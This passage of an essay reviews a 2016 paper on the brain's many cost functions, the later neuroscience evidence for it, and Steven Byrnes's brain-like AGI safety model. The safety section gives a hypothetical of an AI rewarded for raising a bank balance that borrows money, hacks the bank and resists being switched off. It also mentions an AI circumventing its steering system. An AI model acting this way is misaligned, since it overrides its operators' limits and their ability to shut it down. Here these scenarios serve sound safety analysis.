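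Francioni and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*, avoided this problem by choosing what the neurons would contribute. They connected mice to a brain–computer interface and rewarded them for controlling two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each. Marblestone and colleagues had hoped for a similar experiment, in which researchers impose a goal and watch the brain learn it. The dendrites carried signals whose sign depended on the neuron's role in the task, and these signals predicted how its activity would change during learning. When the researchers disrupted the signals with light, the mice learned less well.

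This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that the brain sends individual neurons their own learning signals. A single reward signal broadcast to every neuron couldn't have been positive for some cells and negative for their neighbors. But the chosen neurons controlled the interface directly, which makes them more like the output layer of a network than its hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain can assign credit to neurons that affect the outcome only through many others.

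The experiment doesn't refute O'Reilly either. The neurons were in layer 5, the main output layer of the cortex, and O'Reilly already accepts that the dendrites of such neurons support a fast, specialized kind of learning. On that view, the rest of the cortex could still learn by comparing predictions with outcomes. The same experiment on neurons that don't directly control the interface would be more informative. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggested that the cortex may use "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers, but also said that nobody knows.

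### Evidence for many cost functions

The second hypothesis, that different brain areas have different cost functions, is hard to test, as Marblestone and colleagues recognized at the time. Two areas may do different things because they optimize different cost functions or because they receive different inputs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to find the training signals.

Work on the fruit fly has come closest to showing that different parts of a brain optimize different cost functions, the paper's second hypothesis. About 20 types of dopamine neuron send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, a center for learning about smells, and each compartment learns its own classification of odors. The compartments share a common set of odor representations, so their differences are harder to explain by their inputs. The wiring also fits the third hypothesis, that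 optimization happens within a pre-structured architecture. Genes specify some of the wiring precisely, some is effectively random, and some comes from learning.

At least one brain, the fly's, therefore delivers many training signals to many places. But these might all be parts of one overall reward, with some neurons signaling food and others danger, in which case the fly would have one goal conveyed by 20 signals. The mushroom body is also a fairly simple learning system, and the mammalian cortex may not work the same way. Marblestone and colleagues used the fly as an example in 2016, so it doesn't count as a later confirmation of their prediction.

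Songbirds provide better evidence that a brain can construct its own cost function. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, then practices thousands of times and compares the results with its memory. In 2016, researchers were only beginning to map the pathways involved. Marblestone's later essay in *Asterisk* describes dopamine neurons that signal whether a note came out closer to the older bird's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the bird performs the song without correcting it.

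The bird generates this score internally and can turn it off when practice would be unhelpful. This closely matches what the 2016 paper proposed, but it is only one signal for one skill. The brain might treat a good note as another kind of reward, like food, and learn from it through a general reward system. To support region-specific cost functions, researchers would have to show that the song signal trains the song circuits and no others.

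The evidence is less direct for mammals. Marblestone's essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that each cost function or learning rule might have its own identifiable cell or synapse types. If these older regions produce many specialized training signals, they would plausibly need many cell types.

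But these regions also keep the animal breathing and regulate its temperature, hormones and sleep, so they might need just as many cell types even if they never trained the cortex. Experiments on particular circuits are a bit more informative. Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company, and David Anderson's lab at Caltech found hypothalamic neurons involved in deciding when to mate. These circuits clearly provide specific motives, but neither these findings nor the cell counts show whether they also train particular areas of cortex.

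### The forecast about machine learning

Marblestone and colleagues expected machine learning to increasingly use many cost functions that shape different modules of a network. For several years the field did the opposite. In 2019 the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that simple, general methods with enormous amounts of computing power and data beat hand-crafted designs, which he called the "bitter lesson". Language models provided strong evidence for this. Developers trained one large network, end to end, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning without a separate cost function for each.

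The forecast looks better if one considers all of training. After next-token prediction, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for things like giving answers that people prefer or writing code that passes tests. The 2016 paper suggested that a network able to tell kinds of buildings apart could act as a critic for another network that constructs them. Developers now do something similar when they train one model to predict people's preferences and use its scores to train another. Marblestone and colleagues also expected engineers to train networks on one problem, then share them and retrain them for other problems, which is now routine.

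But these rewards generally adjust the whole network. The paper predicted that cost functions would vary both over the course of training and between parts of the network, and they have come to vary much more over training. The forecast was about half right, and the half that failed is the one most closely tied to the idea that the brain has specialized areas.

Language models can acquire very general abilities from a simple objective if they have enough data, but this is limited evidence about the brain. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording were trying to explain how animals learn from far less data, and specialized cost functions might still be the explanation.

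In *Asterisk*, Marblestone accepts that brain-inspired AI lost ground after about 2020. He says that modern AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, but thinks researchers have neglected training signals. Speaking to Patel, he called this a "personal hunch" and said that machine learning researchers like mathematically simple loss functions, whereas evolution may have built many complicated ones that switch on in different brain areas at different ages.

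Marblestone's view of the cortex seems to have shifted. The 2016 paper proposed different objectives for different cortical areas, but in the interview he takes seriously the possibility that the cortex is a general prediction engine, in which any area can learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. The *Asterisk* essay, which draws on Steven Byrnes's model of the brain, places most of the specialized signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In this model, evolution still specifies many cost functions, but the cortex does less to generate them.

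### The case for brain maps

Marblestone and colleagues argued that mapping the brain's wiring in detail is worthwhile even if the brain learns most of its abilities. They wanted large-scale maps to show how the brain implements optimization, where its training signals come from, and which structures exist to make learning easier. Researchers can't work out a cost function from recordings unless they know which cells deliver errors and which cells learn from them, because some neurons in a circuit may generate the error signals and others may have nothing to do with learning.

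Marblestone now pursues this agenda as chief executive of Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up research organizations for projects too large for an ordinary lab. In *Asterisk*, he writes that testing Byrnes's ideas without a more unified map of the brain would be a somewhat undirected search, and that the necessary mapping projects would probably take more than a few years to produce useful results.

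A wiring map wouldn't be enough, since it shows which neurons connect but not what a signal means or how a synapse responds to it. Researchers would also have to record from the pathways and interfere with them, as Francioni's group did in mice. The fruit fly is a good animal for combining these methods, because researchers have a full map of its brain and know where its 20 or so types of dopamine neuron send their signals.

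## How does the paper bear on the safety of brain-like AGI?

Marblestone and colleagues' paper isn't about AI safety. But if an animal's cost functions shape what it comes to want, then anyone who builds an AI that learns like a brain has to choose its cost functions, and could choose badly. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, works on this problem. He calls such an AI brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that learns and makes decisions on principles similar to the brain's.

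### How the two lines of work met

Byrnes seems to have reached the problem independently. In *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), he argued that older parts of the brain supply the training signals for the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. He had found little neuroscience that addressed his questions, though he suspected he was repeating existing work. A few months later, in *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), he wrote that he hadn't seen any literature that treated the steering of the neocortex as a problem. This was a little unfair to the 2016 paper, since its bootstrap cost functions are a partial answer. He either didn't know the paper or didn't think it addressed his question.

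By March 2021 Marblestone was commenting on Byrnes's drafts, and Byrnes thanks him for this at the end of *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*. That June, in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes described his discussion of dopamine as "inspired by" the 2016 paper, because he too argued that different brain areas learn from different training signals.

The paper influenced Byrnes on a fairly specific point. His division of the brain into an innate trainer and a learner was already in the 2020 posts. The idea that owes most to the paper is that separate circuits have separate rewards. He later left this idea out of his main series on AI safety for brevity, so it plays little part in his safety argument.

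Marblestone later brought the two together in *Asterisk*, and some neuroscientists have since done the same. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint about why some brain regions have so many cell types, adopts Byrnes's division of the brain, cites the 2016 paper and thanks both Byrnes and Marblestone.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes sets out his model in an online series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he revised in January 2026. He divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch, meaning that their contents start out random or empty. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and he calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. Their learning algorithms and large-scale wiring are innate, but their early outputs are useless,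 perhaps just random twitches.

The rest is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares it to the part of a company's tax software that specifies which forms to attach for which state. The brain's equivalents are rules like "when I'm cold, get goosebumps". Some of these rules work without learning. For example, a mouse's brainstem apparently has a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and makes the mouse run.

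The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem, largely by sending it rewards. Byrnes uses this to explain why people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though their cortexes run roughly similar algorithms. Innate drives, such as hunger and curiosity, make up the reward function. They differ from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which come from both innate drives and learned knowledge.

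In this model each subsystem needs its own sensory input. Visual input goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks this duplication is necessary. The visual cortex learns its own way of representing birds, so the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to a bird, and can't connect those neurons to an escape circuit. The genes can connect a fixed detector in the brainstem to that circuit, although the detector is much cruder.

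### How an instinct could respond to an idea

The same difficulty makes it hard to explain what makes the brainstem send a reward when people react strongly to things that no innate circuit could detect. The 2016 paper left this problem mostly open. A bootstrap cost function starts from something an innate circuit can detect, such as a certain kind of motion, and trains the cortex to recognize something more complex. But someone who loses a bet and can't repay a loan shark feels terrible, even though nothing in the brainstem that sends the negative reward represents debt.

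Byrnes's answer is the Thought Assessor, a learned circuit that predicts one Steering Subsystem signal from what the animal is thinking. His usual example of an instinct connecting to a learned concept is fear of spiders. Suppose the superior colliculus detects something small, dark and scuttling, and the brainstem triggers a flinch. The flinch then provides the correct answer for supervised learning. As Byrnes points out in *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, it is easy to calculate afterwards that one should have flinched, but flinching in time requires a prediction. The Thought Assessor receives input from many cortical neurons and learns which tend to be active just before a flinch.

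This could work through a simple error-correcting rule. Suppose two groups of cortical neurons feed the predictor, one representing spiders and the other the garage where they live. Both connections start at a strength of 0. The prediction is the sum of the active connections' strengths, and the correct answer is 1 for a flinch and 0 for no flinch. Each active connection then changes by half the error.

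On the first visit to the garage there is a spider, so both connections rise from 0 to 0.5. On the second visit there is no spider. The garage connection alone predicts 0.5, but no flinch follows, so the connection falls to 0.25. A third visit, with a spider, raises the spider connection to 0.625 and the garage connection to 0.375. A fourth visit, without a spider, lowers the garage connection to about 0.19. If the visits keep alternating, the spider connection approaches 1 and the garage connection approaches 0.

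Hearing the word "spider" activates some of the same cortical neurons as seeing a spider, so the predictor responds to the word too. That response can lead the brainstem to trigger a flinch before the superior colliculus has detected anything. The genes never had to specify what the word means or which neurons store the concept. The brainstem doesn't have to act on every prediction, since it also uses its own sensory input and the state of the body.

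Thought Assessors would also let the Steering Subsystem evaluate plans. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes suggests that thinking of a plan produces a set of predictions, such as whether it will involve salivating, shivering or cringing. The hypothalamus and brainstem then calculate a reward from these predictions. A plan expected to involve salivation gets a bigger reward when the animal is hungry, so a person can want to go to a restaurant even though the hypothalamus and brainstem have no representation of restaurants.

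Marblestone writes in *Asterisk* that Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds to thousands of Thought Assessors. In one of the best-developed examples, an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict that reaction in more and more abstract situations, until an adult laughs at a socially awkward joke.

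The spider story has little support. Byrnes admits in a footnote to *Inner alignment in the brain* that he has no good evidence for it. Researchers once showed pictures of spiders to a person who had a working midbrain visual system but no visual cortex, and nothing happened. Byrnes suspects, based partly on introspection, that the spider has to move. He treats a similar account of how babies attend to faces as well established, which seems too confident because researchers still disagree about it.

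### Where the two accounts differ

In both accounts, innate training signals shape what the cortex learns. The accounts differ on how much the signals vary within the cortex. In slides titled *Integrating Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone described the brain's cost functions as diverse and "area-specific". Byrnes thinks all of the neocortex runs more or less the same algorithm, with settings and innate wiring that vary from place to place.

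The gap is smaller than it sounds, because Byrnes also thinks that cortical areas learn to predict different things and that some get different dopamine signals, or none. He gives a good reason, using the crew of a *Star Wars* spaceship as an example. If Chewbacca steers perfectly while Han Solo shoots badly, both learn the wrong lesson from a single score for the whole ship. The errors might average out eventually, but the two would learn faster from separate scores, and speed matters for an animal because it may get eaten if it learns too slowly.

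Songbirds provide some evidence for separate scores. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* quotes a finding that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in one midbrain area connect to the bird's song system, but these neurons carried the signals about errors in the song. Most of the neurons that connect to other movement areas carried no information about singing. This is close to what the 2016 paper's second hypothesis predicts, and harder to explain if the brain broadcasts one general reward.

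The two accounts also assign different roles to the basal ganglia. Marblestone and colleagues suggested that this evolutionarily old set of structures helps determine when and how the cortex learns. Byrnes puts the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, in the Learning Subsystem. On his account the striatum mostly learns, as the cortex does, and the hypothalamus and brainstem guide that learning. Which account is right affects where researchers should look for the source of human motives.

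### Why the choice of reward function matters

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggested that evolution may have separated the brain's optimizer from its cost functions. If so, engineers could copy the optimizer without the cost functions, which would give them a very capable learner with none of the motives that let people live together.

Byrnes argues that this is the likely outcome. He thinks a brain-like AGI would need a few innate drives to become intelligent, probably including curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human language. But it wouldn't need the social instincts behind compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can understand ethics, make elaborate plans and do science without being moved by ethics in the usual way. This shows that a general intelligence doesn't need typical social instincts, though not quite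 that it needs none, since Byrnes grants that sociopaths have some.

Nobody yet knows how the brain implements social instincts, and developers don't need to know to build something powerful. So by default, Byrnes expects them to leave these instincts out and write simpler reward functions for whatever they want done. Suppose a company rewards its AI for increasing a bank balance. This works well while the AI's abilities are limited. Once it is more capable, it might borrow money or hack into the bank. It might also resist being switched off, since it couldn't increase the balance after that. Byrnes thinks even rewards that sound benign could go wrong like this, because nobody knows how to write one that would reliably keep such a system under control.

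Byrnes argues that the AI would not pick up good motives simply by becoming intelligent. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he points out that if the game-playing program MuZero always received a reward of zero, it would produce random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. That is a fair point about MuZero, but MuZero doesn't learn from human culture. Stronger evidence comes from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control parenting and sociality, just as others control aggression.

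Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into an older part with drives and a neocortex that learns, draws the opposite conclusion about risk. He argues that a neocortex has no goals of its own, so an artificial one would be no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes agrees about the neocortex but replies that nobody plans to build only a neocortex. A useful AGI will also need something to set its goals, and the danger depends on how people build that part.

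Even a perfect copy of human social instincts might not be enough to make a brain-like AGI safe. A commenter on *Inner alignment in the brain* worried that a much stronger neocortex could find ways to trick or circumvent the system steering it. Byrnes agreed that this would happen by default. He hoped that less powerful AIs could help steer more powerful ones, or that an AGI could start out with no desire to undermine its steering, but he wasn't confident that either would work.

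### Learning from how brains steer themselves

In *Asterisk*, Marblestone proposes finding out how the brain produces its social rewards, then using the same methods in AI. Researchers would map and compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. They would also try to identify which Thought Assessors each species has and which primitive signals give rise to something like friendliness. If two species learn in much the same way but only one is strongly cooperative, the differences between their steering circuits would be a good place to look for the source of cooperation.

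Marblestone connects this to a suggestion by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has become more optimistic about alignment because maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence its much more intelligent mother. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks it could become a real, if speculative, research program.

He doesn't present this as a near-term or straightforward way to align AI, and he accepts that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. The brain-mapping projects would also take years, so the results could easily arrive too late.

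The preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* similarly suggests that AI may be hard to align partly because its objectives are too simple compared with the elaborate system of competing drives that evolution built.

But a complicated reward function isn't necessarily a safe one. The same preprint describes how people's innate liking for calorie-dense food now leads them to eat too much sugar. Evolution "designed" human drives to promote survival and reproduction, but people routinely satisfy them in ways that do neither. More encouragingly, most people still care about others, and Marblestone wants to understand this. Engineers would still have to check that the same circuitry produced the same result in a very different kind of mind.

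### How much depends on the neuroscience?

Byrnes's neuroanatomy is speculative, and he has often had to change it. He first proposed that when the cortex learns to predict a racing heart, the prediction causes one. He rejected this because the cortex could predict a racing heart without causing it, just as a person whose arm is limp can predict that someone else will lift it. He then proposed that the brainstem rewards the cortex for reacting early, but dropped that too, in favor of the supervised learning in the spider example. He has since said that practically all the neuroanatomy in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* is at least partly wrong, though he mostly stands by its arguments about why a brain would benefit from several kinds of training signal.

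Neuroscientists and psychologists also disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. O'Reilly accepts that it does. Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject the idea, as would researchers who think evolution gives the cortex something like a pretrained network. If the skeptics are right, some human social instincts might depend on innate content in the cortex, which a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would not include.

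This would be a serious problem for Marblestone's research proposal, which depends on knowing where in the brain to look, but it would do less damage to the basic safety argument. Whether compassion comes from the hypothalamus or from innate circuits in the cortex, a developer who copied only the brain's general learning algorithm would leave it out. The argument would fail only if that algorithm, together with ordinary experience, could produce human-like concern for others.

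### What if language models are enough?

Marblestone concedes that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning or a brain-like design, Byrnes's model has little bearing on AI safety. Byrnes thinks they can't. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says current models fall "wildly, comically short" of being able to found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. They can do some narrow parts of the work, but people have to assign the tasks and keep the project on track.

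Byrnes attributes this to how language models learn. He thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating people, which makes them fairly good at following instructions sensibly but bad at figuring out things that people don't already know. The last part of this claim now looks doubtful, since by late 2026 language models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

His point about autonomy is harder to dismiss. Proofs are much easier to check than business strategies, so a model could be very good at mathematics and still need people to keep a long project on track. But a limit of 2026 models doesn't show that language models need a brain-like design to overcome it.

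Part of Byrnes's argument could apply even if language models become AGI. Developers already have to decide what to reward when they train language models with reinforcement learning. Byrnes says that getting an AI to follow instructions in a common-sense way is an unsolved problem for reinforcement learning agents in general, not just brain-like ones. The more a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the more it matters whether the rewards capture what people want. The case for studying the hypothalamus would be weaker, though, because a reward that produces kindness in a brain might have a different effect in a language model.
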